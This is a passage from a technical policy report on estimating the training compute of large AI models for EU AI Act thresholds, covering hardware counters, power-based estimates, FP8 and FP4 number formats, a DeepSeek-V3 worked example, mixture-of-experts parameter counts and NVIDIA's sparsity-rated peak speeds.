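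Errors in the other factors count against the same margin. Meta's model card also gives a total of 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models. Using that total for the 405B model alone would put the true count 22% below the estimate, even if the utilization figure were exact. If the true utilization were also 11% below the assumed value, the combined error would exceed the margin.

Near a threshold, a permitted error can determine whether a model is classified as above or below it. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP complies with the accuracy rule even if the true count is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's line for systemic risk. The margin seems reasonable for forecasts, since nobody knows the exact utilization in advance. There is less reason for it after training, when the developer can count the tokens it processed or read the logs.

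### Activity counters

NVIDIA's chips contain counters that record how busy their parts are, and the company's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) software reads them. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists the ones that matter here:

| Counter | What it records |
|---|---|
| Graphics engine active | Share of time the graphics or compute engine was active |
| SM active | Share of cycles in which a compute unit had work assigned |
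| Tensor pipe active | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were working |
| FP16, FP32 and FP64 pipes active | Share of cycles in which the separate arithmetic units for each format were working |
| DRAM active | Share of cycles in which the chip's memory was sending or receiving data |

The graphics engine counter is close to the "GPU utilization" of monitoring tools. NVIDIA's documentation defines it as the fraction of time that any portion of the graphics or compute engines was active. The tensor counter is far more useful for counting operations, because matrix multiplications make up about 99.8% of the operations in a transformer layer, and the tensor cores do nearly all of them. Pedersen and colleagues turn it into a utilization figure with one correction for clock speed:

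utilization ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock ÷ maximum tensor clock)

Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and its clock averages 1,464 MHz, which is 80% of 1,830 MHz. Its utilization is then 40%, and we can calculate without any information about the model that it does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour in BF16.

Despite their names, the FP16, FP32 and FP64 counters in a machine log mostly don't reveal the number format used in training. The multiplications that dominate training run on the tensor cores, and the tensor counter records active cycles in the same way for every format, even though an active cycle does twice as many operations in FP8 as in BF16. The log therefore shows what share of its peak a chip achieved, but the analyst needs another source for the format to know which peak applies.

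Pedersen and colleagues tested the method on isolated matrix multiplications, where they knew the exact number of operations. The method's utilization estimates were usually within 1 to 3 percentage points of the true values and slightly too high. One reason is that the chip multiplies matrices in blocks of fixed size and fills incomplete blocks with zeros, which adds 2% to 3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices.

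The two measurements agreed less closely on real training jobs. Across the 608 NVIDIA jobs, the averages from software and counters were nearly identical (25.1% and 25.0%), but the two figures for the same job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. That is about a quarter of the typical value and would use up most of the Commission's margin. The match was better in the groups with 768 or more chips, where the average difference was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, or 2% to 12% of the software's figure. The counters therefore look accurate enough for the large runs that regulators care about.

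The counters also exposed errors in the architecture-based count. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported an MFU of 54%, which would have made the job one of the most efficient in NVIDIA's fleet, while the counters indicated 26%. The model shrank its data before sending it through part of the network, but the software had counted the operations as if the data were full size. The corrected count gave 18%. The counter figure was much closer to this than the original count was, but still exceeded it by more than recomputation alone usually adds. In a second group of jobs, the software counted every layer as a standard attention layer although the model mixed several kinds, and it reported 25% where the counters gave 16%.

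Collecting the data is easy on recent chips. DCGM takes a reading every second by default and can take one every tenth of a second. Each clock speed reading is a momentary sample, but Pedersen and colleagues found that readings 30 seconds apart gave an average within about 0.2 points over a 50-minute test. But NVIDIA warns that on chips of the A100's generation and earlier, some counters share hardware and cannot run at the same time, so a complete log may not exist.

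### What a log includes that the law does not

Counters record all the work a chip does, whatever its purpose. The Commission lets developers leave out evaluations, recomputed activations and failed experiments whose results they discard. Developers often pause training to test the model on the same chips, so the logged total includes those tests. Removing them requires records from the developer's scheduling software showing which job ran on which chip and when.

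According to Erben and colleagues, current tools cannot measure each program's utilization separately when several programs share a chip. If one program trains in BF16 while another answers users' questions in FP8, the counters give a single figure for both. They recommend applying the peak throughput of the narrowest format in use to the whole chip, so that any error is an overestimate. On an H100, this would double the count for BF16 work, because it uses a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s instead of 989. They think such sharing is rare in the largest training runs because it makes memory hard to manage.

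Repeated steps also inflate the log. When a chip fails, the software usually returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work since then, so the log contains those steps twice. The Commission's list of exclusions does not include the lost steps, but its general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which would leave them out. Erben and colleagues explicitly exclude discarded branches of training. The excess is normally small, but a developer that abandons a week of training in a 78-day run and returns to an earlier copy adds about 9% to the log.

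All of these raise the count, but work on hardware the developer does not control lowers it, because the developer's logs omit that work. For example, a developer may rent extra chips from a second cloud provider, or pay another company for access to a model and train on its answers. A log total below the architecture-based count is therefore more worrying than one above it, since evaluations and repeated steps only explain why a total would be too high.

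### Estimating operations from power

An inspector who cannot read the counters might still measure how much electricity the chips use. In a 2026 experiment, one researcher estimated the operations of small training runs on two NVIDIA V100s, an older data-centre chip, without looking at the training code. The estimator used power draw, memory activity and traffic between the chips. It took the energy used above the idle level, subtracted amounts for moving data and for fixed overhead, and divided the remainder by the energy per operation. The researcher derived the constants in this calculation from training runs whose operation counts came from PyTorch's software counter.

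The test covered 88 configurations of model size, text length and batch size, all in FP16, each run ten times. The researcher set the constants using two thirds of the configurations, tested the estimator on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1% with all three signals and 12.9% with power alone, so adding the memory and traffic readings made the estimate worse. A small neural network that combined all the signals reduced the median error to 10.4%. Deliberately evasive workloads raised the error.

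The median error of 10.4% is well within the Commission's margin, but half of the estimates were worse, and results from two chips and synthetic text may not hold for a cluster of 16,000 chips. The test also used only one number format. Narrower formats need less energy per operation, so constants from FP16 runs would probably undercount the operations of an FP8 run. The researcher also discarded configurations that kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time, which removed cases where waiting would have weakened the link between power and arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, which uses MFU to predict power, excludes work limited by memory speed for the same reason.

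Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could infer chip-hours from the energy used in training, which developers have to document under the AI Act. The regulator would need readings from an electricity meter, because a developer can calculate an energy figure from its chip-hours. Meta's model card lists a peak power capacity of 700 watts per chip, and multiplying that by 30.84 million hours gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours. If a developer calculated its energy figure this way, dividing it by 700 watts would only return the hours it declared.

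### Metering on the chip

Counters and power readings are useful only if someone trustworthy collects them. NVIDIA already has software that gathers counter data centrally. Its *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent, a small program that runs on each enrolled machine and collects DCGM readings at regular intervals. The software is meant for companies monitoring their own chips, and the machine's owner chooses whether to enrol, so a regulator could not rely on it without further safeguards.

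Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a system for monitoring large training runs. As part of this system, the chip's firmware would occasionally save a record of the model parameters in the chip's memory, and inspectors would later check it against the developer's account of the run. This could link a chip to a particular model, but it would not count operations directly.

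A true compute meter would keep a running total of operations for each number format and protect it from tampering. NVIDIA's chips can already do part of this. Pedersen and colleagues read tensor operation counts for specific formats with a profiler, a tool that analyses one program in detail. The profiler slows the program down and someone has to attach it to each job, so it does not suit a run that lasts for months. Separate counters for each format in DCGM would remove the main ambiguity in today's logs. They would still record the format the hardware used, which can differ from the one the developer chose, because NVIDIA's software sometimes runs work in one format on the circuits for another.

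### The case for counting hardware

Erben and colleagues compare the two approaches and recommend the hardware-based one for regulation, mainly because it works for any training method. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, ran its network many times to evaluate possible moves before each actual move. A formula based on parameters and training examples would need a special term for that search, whereas chip-hours include it automatically. Erben and colleagues also value the method because it is simple and lets developers keep a model's design and dataset size secret. Cloud providers could confirm some of the inputs.

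They note that the approach cannot separate the compute of one technique from that of another, so a law that excluded certain techniques from the count would force developers to run them on separate chips. Splitting the work this way could slow training, because the chips would have to exchange more data. They therefore advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques. The Commission's guidelines do exclude some, including the training of auxiliary models that score another model's answers.

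The volume of records is also a problem. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and each failure changes which chips are working. One reading per second from each chip over 90 days would produce nearly 800 billion values for a single counter. They suggest that regulators instead accept the typical number of chips, their average utilization and the total running time. These figures make the reports manageable, but they hide the evaluations, restarts and changes of format that a regulator would need to see to interpret them.

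Whether the chip-hour method protects a developer's secrets depends on where the utilization figure comes from. If the developer reports model FLOP utilization (MFU), the figure is calculated from the model's size and the number of tokens, so a regulator who wants to check it has to ask for both. The regulator can avoid asking only by trusting the developer's figure or by taking utilization from hardware counters, which requires knowing the number format.

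Erben and colleagues compared 23 models for which both estimates were possible. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and earlier work found differences of up to two. The Commission's 30% margin is smaller than either difference. Erben and colleagues propose that guidance on measurement use the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which lies closer to the smaller one. If a developer's estimates were 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean 0.99 × 10^25, just below the EU's threshold. A rule meant to catch underreporting should probably not favour the lower figure. It would be better to ask the developer to explain the difference, because a specific cause, such as a long-context stage or an assumed utilization, usually shows which estimate is wrong.

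## Counting runs trained in FP8 and FP4

The number format can also make a developer's two estimates disagree, because only the hardware-based count depends on the format's peak throughput. Knowing that a developer trained in FP4 isn't enough to choose the right peak, because such a run does part of its arithmetic in wider formats and gains much less speed than the datasheet suggests.

### What runs in the narrow format

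In low-precision training, the program stores the parameters in FP32 and makes a rounded copy in FP8 or FP4 for the matrix multiplications. It applies each update to the FP32 parameters. A single update is usually much smaller than the distance between neighbouring FP4 values, so a program that stored only FP4 parameters would round most updates away.

The six in 6ND comes from three matrix multiplications in each linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters), one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In NVIDIA's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), all three take FP4 inputs and give results in BF16 or FP32. Most of the operations in the architecture-based count therefore move to the narrow format, and the rest of the program stays in wider ones:

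| Part of training | Format in NVIDIA's FP4 method |
|---|---|
| Most linear layers | FP4 |
| About 15% of linear layers, mostly the last ones | BF16 or FP8 |
| Attention | BF16 or FP32 |
| Embeddings, output layer, normalization | BF16 or FP32 |
| Adding up results across chips that share a layer | BF16 |
| Stored parameters, accumulated gradients and the optimizer's running averages | FP32 |

The gradients show how each parameter should change, and the optimizer is the part of the program that uses them to update the parameters.

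An FP4 operation is only partly done in FP4. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, the tensor cores multiply FP4 values but add the products in higher precision and output the sum in FP32. Similarly, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an account of the hardware behind one of DeepSeek's models, reports that H100-generation chips add FP8 products in a 22-bit format. About half of the operations in a matrix multiplication are additions, so "FP4" and "FP8" describe the inputs better than the arithmetic.

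The last layers are an exception because training diverged (the loss rose out of control) when NVIDIA put every linear layer of its test models in FP4. In its main run, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA kept the first two and last eight blocks in BF16, or 16% of the linear layers. Tests on the same model suggested that keeping only the last four blocks in BF16 would have been enough.

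*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) reached the same conclusion with a better method. An 8-billion-parameter model trained entirely in FP4 diverged after about 300 billion tokens. A close variant of the method had worked on small models in short runs, so the problem seems to appear only at scale. Nobody has published the share of layers that a model with several hundred billion parameters would need to keep in BF16. The 15% figure comes from models with 8 to 30 billion total parameters, and it could be too high or too low for a frontier model.

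FP8 training makes fewer demands. In one of NVIDIA's FP8 speed tests, only the first and last layers stayed in BF16.

### The NVFP4 format

FP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, which gives the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Few numbers in a model are close to one of these, so the program divides each group of numbers by a common scale factor before rounding.

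In NVFP4, each block of 16 neighbouring values shares one scale factor, stored in FP8. If the largest value in a block is 0.9, the scale factor is 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15, so 0.9 becomes 6, the largest value FP4 can hold. A value of 0.2 in the same block becomes 1.33, which rounds to 1.5 and represents 0.225. A value of 0.03 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. Rounding therefore changes large values little but makes small ones less accurate or zero, and the loss is greatest in a block with one very large value.

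NVFP4 shares an FP8 scale factor among each block of 16 values, while the older MXFP4 format shares one among 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. With the smaller block, an outlier reduces the precision of fewer other values, and an FP8 scale can fit the block's largest value more closely. NVFP4 also applies a second scale factor, in FP32, to the whole matrix, because FP8 scales alone have too small a range. Including the block's scale factor, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per value.

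FP8 training can use scale factors in the same way. DeepSeek used one scale for every 128 consecutive values in a layer's input and one for every 128 × 128 block of parameters. Blackwell chips have a built-in version, MXFP8, with one scale per 32 values. The chips DeepSeek used lacked this support, so the program had to move partial results out of the tensor cores to apply the scales, which took extra time.

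### Steps that keep FP4 training stable

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines the high-precision layers with three other techniques. All of them deal with rounding errors that would otherwise build up over trillions of tokens.

The program uses stochastic rounding for the gradients. It rounds 1.3 up to 1.5 60% of the time and down to 1 the other 40%, rather than always rounding to 1.5, the nearest FP4 value, so the errors average out to zero. To handle outliers, it applies a random Hadamard transform, multiplying both inputs of the parameter-gradient calculation by a matrix that mixes each group of 16 values and so spreads one extreme value over the whole group. The transform cancels out in the result because it is the same for both inputs.

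Two-dimensional scaling keeps the forward and backward passes consistent. The backward pass reads the parameter matrix with rows and columns swapped, so with scaling blocks that run along rows, the two passes would round the same parameter differently. NVIDIA therefore uses one scale for each 16 × 16 block of parameters. Removing any one of these techniques partway through the 12-billion-parameter run made the loss worse.

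Methods for training in FP8 and FP4 are still changing. Agrusa and colleagues got lower loss by going back to one-dimensional blocks and rounding the parameters again for the backward pass. They also found that the methods that look best in the first 150 billion tokens often fall behind later, so short tests are a poor guide to which method developers will settle on.

The transforms add a little work that 6ND leaves out. Multiplying by a 16 × 16 matrix takes 32 operations per value. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, that adds about 0.8% to the parameter-gradient multiplication and less than 0.3% to the whole training step. Agrusa and colleagues use 128 × 128 matrices on two of the three multiplications, which would add about 3% in such a layer unless the software uses a faster algorithm. A machine log would include these operations if they ran on the tensor cores, but they are too few to explain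 a large gap between the log and a declared figure.

### Nominal and measured speed

According to NVIDIA's paper, Blackwell's tensor cores run twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. FP4 is four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300, a later version of the chip. Bit width doesn't reliably predict these speedups. A 6-bit format runs no faster than FP8 on either chip, while halving the width from FP8 to FP4 triples the speed on the GB300.

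Training gains much less. In a comparison for developers, NVIDIA measured training throughput per chip with the same batch size and text length in each format:

| | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 (NVFP4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal speed on a GB200 (BF16 = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Measured throughput (TFLOP/s per chip) | 1,165 | 1,547 | 1,850 |
| Measured speed (BF16 = 1) | 1 | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| Utilization, if the BF16 run reaches 50% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
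| Chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP (millions) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The last two rows follow from the measured figures and the nominal ratios. MXFP8 reached 1,540 TFLOP/s, nearly the same as ordinary FP8 with one scale per matrix.

NVIDIA's throughput table does not name the chip, but it is most likely the B200. The same article says the gains were on Blackwell, and its accuracy tests ran on the B200, a Blackwell chip. The table's 1,165 TFLOP/s in BF16 rules out the H100, which peaks at 989. If the chip is the B200, the nominal ratios for the GB200 should apply, since the two chips share a design.

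Some of the FP4 gain may come from memory. Narrower values take up less space, and NVIDIA used the saved space to process four sequences at a time instead of two. A run that could not increase its batch size might gain less than 1.59×.

Most of the shortfall comes from the parts of training that do not speed up. If a share f of the BF16 running time goes to work that becomes k times faster, the whole run becomes faster by

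S = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

The estimate of f is about 49% for both FP8 (k = 2, measured S = 1.33) and FP4 (k = 4, measured S = 1.59). Some of this agreement may be luck, because the two tests used different numbers of sequences and kept different layers in BF16. Still, the results suggest that about half of the time in the BF16 run went to multiplications that a narrower format speeds up, and the other half to attention, the unconverted layers, memory traffic and communication between chips.

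The formula gives a rough forecast for other chips. On a GB300, with k = 6, the same run would be about 1.7 times as fast as in BF16. Even infinitely fast FP4 circuits would only double the speed, because they wouldn't shorten the other half of the BF16 run time. Developers of FP4 software are trying to shorten that half, which would raise the limit.

Utilization against the format's own peak therefore falls as the format narrows. A developer that reaches 50% utilization in BF16 on a GB200 reaches about 20% in FP4, even though its chips do 59% more useful work per hour. An analyst who applies the 50% to the FP4 peak overcounts by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.59, or about 2.5. The factor is about 1.5 for FP8, and about 3.5 for FP4 on a GB300 if the forecast above is right.

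### Which peak to use

The European Commission defines H in its hardware formula as the "peak theoretical performance" of the chips without naming a number format, so either the BF16 or the FP8 peak of an H100 fits. The Commission's H100 example uses the BF16 peak but doesn't give the model's training format. If the developer trained that model in FP8, and the analyst used the FP8 peak and kept the 50% utilization, the result would double from 6.5 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, so the choice has no legal effect here, but it could for a model near 10^25 FLOP.

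Erben and colleagues are more specific. They recommend using the datasheet peak for the training format, with a separate peak for each phase if the format changes during a run. Their advice to use the narrowest format's peak applies to chips that several programs share. For a single run that mixes formats, they suggest looking only at the matrix multiplications, since the remaining FP32 work is negligible.

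That works for a BF16 run with some FP32 arithmetic around the edges. It doesn't settle the matter for FP4, where 15% of the linear layers do their matrix multiplications in BF16. If 85% of the operations run in FP4 and 15% in BF16, the highest speed the chip can reach on the mixture is

1 ÷ (0.85/4 + 0.15/1) ≈ 2.8

times the BF16 peak on a GB200, or 69% of the FP4 peak. Attention in BF16 lowers it further. A developer who extended the narrowest-format rule to such a run would use a peak that the chip could not reach on this work even in theory. Erben and colleagues accept an overestimate on the ground that it suits a law concerned with risk. A margin of safety seems reasonable when an inspector lacks information, but an overcount of 2.5 would put models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP above the EU's line for systemic risk.

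Even with the peak throughput for the mixture of precisions, an estimate that uses a 50% utilization taken from BF16 runs overcounts the compute in NVIDIA's FP4 test by a factor of 1.7, because most of the lost time is unrelated to the BF16 layers.

Utilization should be multiplied by the same peak it was measured against. Many developers state utilization against the BF16 peak whatever format they train in. DeepSeek does this, as does the 2026 paper on FP4 software that reports utilization above 100%. Multiplying such a figure by an H100's FP8 peak instead of its BF16 peak doubles the count.

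Counter readings can also lead to undercounts, because the tensor counter works the same way in every format. An inspector who reads 20% from the counters of an FP8 run and multiplies by the BF16 peak gets about half the true count. This error is worse for a regulator than the overcounts, since it makes a large run look small.

Someone who knows only the chips, the hours and the format can avoid both problems by starting from BF16:

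C ≈ chip-seconds × BF16 peak × usual BF16 utilization × measured speedup

This report uses speedups of 1.33 for FP8 and 1.59 for FP4 until better measurements appear. Both are NVIDIA's figures from one set of tests, and NVIDIA had reason to show the formats at their best because it sells the chips. Compute estimates that use these figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

A run can also change format partway. For developers who want the lowest loss, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* recommends switching from FP4 to BF16 for the last stage of training, when the updates become smaller. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, this stage covered the last 20% of the tokens. At the measured speeds, those tokens would take about 28% of the chip-hours, because BF16 is slower. The Commission already asks developers to apply the formula separately to each stage when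 the number of chips changes. They should do the same when the format changes, using the hours each format took rather than its share of the tokens.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best public case for comparing the methods because DeepSeek published nearly all the data each method requires. The model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it in FP8 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with American export rules. Zhao and colleagues explain that the H800 has slower links between chips than the H100 and is slower in FP64, a 64-bit format that AI training hardly uses.

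The short formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's own estimate is higher, at 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from 6N. Multiplied by the number of tokens, it gives 3.7 × 10^24.

Attention accounts for most of the difference. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second on each chip. At 250 billion operations per token, that is 385 TFLOP/s per chip, which matches the figure they give with the attention term halved. With the full term they get 432 TFLOP/s, or 280 billion operations per token and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP in all. The halved term is about 30 billion operations, 13% of 6N. In Llama 3.1 405B it would be about 2% at this text length. The share is larger in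 DeepSeek-V3 because the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token but still has to do all of the attention.

The chip-hours give much larger numbers if the analyst assumes the Commission's 50% utilization. With the BF16 peak:

(2.788 × 10^6 h) × 3,600 s/h × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP

With the FP8 peak, the estimate is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It would cross the EU's threshold if the analyst assumed 50.4% utilization instead of 50%.

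DeepSeek reports a utilization of 38.9% when the attention term is halved and 43.7% when it is counted in full. Zhao and colleagues state that both figures are relative to the BF16 peak, and dividing 385 TFLOP/s by 38.9% gives that peak, 989 TFLOP/s. Relative to the FP8 peak, the same run's utilization was 19% to 22%.

| How the analyst counts DeepSeek-V3 | Result (10^24 FLOP) | Relative to 3.7 |
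|---|---|---|
| Short formula, 6ND | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek's operations per token, halved attention | 3.7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's operations per token, full attention | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, DeepSeek's utilization (38.9%) | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, 30% utilization, FP8 speedup of 1.33 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, 50% utilization | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Chip-hours, FP8 peak, DeepSeek's utilization (38.9%) | 7.7 | 2.1 |
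| Chip-hours, FP8 peak, 50% utilization | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, utilization measured against the FP8 peak (19.5%) | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The results range from 1.9 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of five, although every row uses published figures or a common assumption. The model, tokens and chip-hours are the same in every row. Most of the spread comes from the peak and the utilization, and the two largest overestimates both involve the FP8 peak.

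DeepSeek calculated its utilization from its operations per token, so neither figure can confirm the other. But a reader can check the declared number of tokens against the chip-hours and the daily rate, without knowing the number formats. At the reported daily rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 2.67 million chip-hours. That is 96% of the declared total, which leaves a plausible 4% for later stages of training and interruptions.

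The estimate from 30% utilization and a speedup of 1.33 is within about 7% of DeepSeek's own count, but this is only one case. NVIDIA measured that speedup on chips with built-in support for block scales, which the H800 lacks. However, NVIDIA estimates that DeepSeek's FP8 method was 38% faster than BF16, close to the 33% assumed here. A better test would be an FP4 run whose developer published the chip-hours, the model's size and the number of tokens.

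### Who trains in FP8 and FP4

NVIDIA's software supported FP8 training for some time before DeepSeek-V3, but Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier large open model that used it. DeepSeek then published its method and the code for the matrix multiplications, and NVIDIA used the same method to train the FP8 model it compared with its FP4 run. In 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described FP8 training as "now widely adopted".

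That is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast that FP8 would become standard around 2028 if the companies with the largest runs changed first, as they did with earlier formats. Epoch AI collected the formats of past models by searching technical reports and code for terms such as "fp16" and having a language model interpret the results. The method was wrong on 8 of the 194 models that the researchers also labelled by hand. More important for counting compute, Epoch AI assigns a mixed-precision run to its narrower format, on the ground that most of the computation happens there. A good part of the computation for a model labelled FP8 may therefore have run in BF16, so the label alone doesn't justify using the FP8 peak.

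FP4 training is at an earlier stage than FP8 training. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, the longest publicly documented FP4 run when its paper came out. By the short formula, the run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Agrusa and colleagues used one trillion tokens in each of their tests, one of which used the design of Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model in a family of open models from NVIDIA. NVIDIA has also announced NVFP4 as the training format for the two larger models, Super and Ultra, so FP4 has moved beyond experiments, at least at NVIDIA.

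The tensor cores of H100s and H800s have no FP4 mode, so an outside analyst who learns that a run used only those chips can rule out any FP4 speedup and has to decide only between BF16 and FP8. Blackwell chips support all three formats, and at NVIDIA's measured speeds the choice of format changes the number of operations per chip-hour by up to 59%. That exceeds the Commission's margin, so a developer that reports chip-hours on Blackwell chips should also report how many of those hours it spent in each format.

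## Counting sparse models and chips rated for sparsity

Like a narrow number format, sparsity lets chips finish a training step sooner than the model's size would suggest. It takes two forms. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. In a weight-sparse model, individual parameters are zero, and a chip with suitable circuits skips the multiplications that involve them. Mixture-of-experts training is common and mainly causes mistakes in the architecture-based count. Weight sparsity seems rare in training, but it still distorts hardware-based counts because the peak speeds NVIDIA quotes for many of its chips assume it.

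### Active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model

An ordinary transformer layer has one feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer has many, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The chip runs the forward and backward passes only through those few, so the other experts add no operations for that token. N in the 6ND formula therefore stands for active parameters.

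*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives enough detail about one of NVIDIA's open models to work out what share of its parameters each token uses. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router picks 6 of 128 experts for each token, and every token also uses 2 more. An expert shrinks the token's list of 2,688 numbers to 1,856 and expands it again, which takes 2 × 2,688 × 1,856, or about 10 million parameters. The layer therefore stores 1.3 billion parameters and uses 80 million of them per token, about 6%. The model's other layers run for every token, which raises the share for the whole model to 10%, or 3.2 billion of 31.6 billion parameters.

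NVIDIA pre-trained the model on 25 trillion tokens, so the count is

6 × (3.2 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Counting all 31.6 billion parameters of Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B would give a training compute of 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the 4.8 × 10^23 obtained from active parameters. The "A3B" in the name stands for 3 billion active parameters, and using that rounded number gives 4.5 × 10^23. NVIDIA also reports 3.6 billion active parameters including embeddings, which gives 5.4 × 10^23. Input embeddings do not belong in the parameter count N, so 4.8 × 10^23 is probably the best estimate. The three estimates based on active parameters are well within the Commission's 30% margin of one another.

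The attention correction should be small for this model. Agrusa and colleagues note that most of the layers that carry information between tokens are Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens.

The tenfold gap matters more for the next model in the family. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 120.6 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active, and again 25 trillion tokens:

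| | Total parameters | Active parameters | 6ND, active (FLOP) | 6ND, all (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 billion | 12 billion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

Counting every parameter would put Super above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although its pre-training used less than a fifth of that much compute. The same mistake would raise the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

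The largest model in the family comes much closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, which NVIDIA pre-trained with an NVFP4 method. Each training token takes about 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP, so the run would reach the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens. If NVIDIA used 25 trillion, as it did for the two smaller models, the total would be 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter, rather than only the active ones, would put the run at the threshold after about 3 trillion tokens.

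Ultra also shows why "active" needs a precise definition. During pre-training, the model has two extra parts that help it predict several tokens ahead. They share the same parameters, so the program uses each parameter twice per token, which takes twelve operations instead of six. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture. N should therefore count a parameter once for each time a token uses it. The effect is small in Ultra because each extra part has only one attention layer and one mixture-of-experts layer.

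A hardware-based count needs no correction for mixture-of-experts models, because an unused expert takes up memory but no computing time. Utilization may be lower, though, if the experts sit on different chips, because the software has to send each token to the right ones and a chip that holds rarely used experts waits for the others. NVIDIA adjusted Super's router during training to spread the tokens more evenly.

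### Mixtures built from finished models

A developer can also assemble a mixture-of-experts model from models it has already trained. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the training compute of the largest one, so combining ten models that took 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 rather than 10^26. They reason that the combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already had. They concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but know of no sign that this happens.

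This seems hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule. If each of the ten models had learned a different subject, all ten runs would have contributed to the combined model's capabilities. Adding the runs together and subtracting any shared starting point would be closer to the rule, and Erben and colleagues recommend this when a developer merges several models into one set of parameters.

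They would instead count each model on its own when a service sends each question to one of several separate models, because no parameters change.

### Structured sparsity and the doubled peak

NVIDIA's version of weight sparsity, called structured sparsity, requires that at least two of every four neighbouring parameters be zero. The chip stores only the other two and their positions. Suppose four parameters are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, and the inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 3. A chip using structured sparsity computes only 0.9 × 2 and −0.4 × 3 and adds the results to get 0.6, which takes two multiplications and two additions instead of the four of each needed without it.

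A matrix with this pattern takes half the time, so NVIDIA credits the chip with twice the speed. NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100 with both speeds and labelled the higher one "effective". NVIDIA's current product page lists only the higher speeds, marked with an asterisk. A reseller's copy of the datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), includes the footnote, which states that these speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it.

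| H100 peak (TFLOP/s) | Without sparsity | With sparsity (as printed) |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, a format between FP32 and BF16 | 495 | 989 |
| BF16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The number 1,979 is therefore both the BF16 peak with sparsity and the FP8 peak without it. Someone who finds "1,979 TFLOP/s" in a developer's documents cannot tell from the number alone which the developer meant. The product page lists the correct peak for a dense BF16 run, 989, in the row for TF32.

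The same ambiguity affects the speeds of individual compute units. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA (2024) gives 2,048 multiply-adds per clock cycle for BF16 on the H100, and 4,096 with sparsity. A multiply-add is two operations, so 2,048 multiply-adds match the 4,096 *operations* per cycle used to calculate the 989 TFLOP/s peak.

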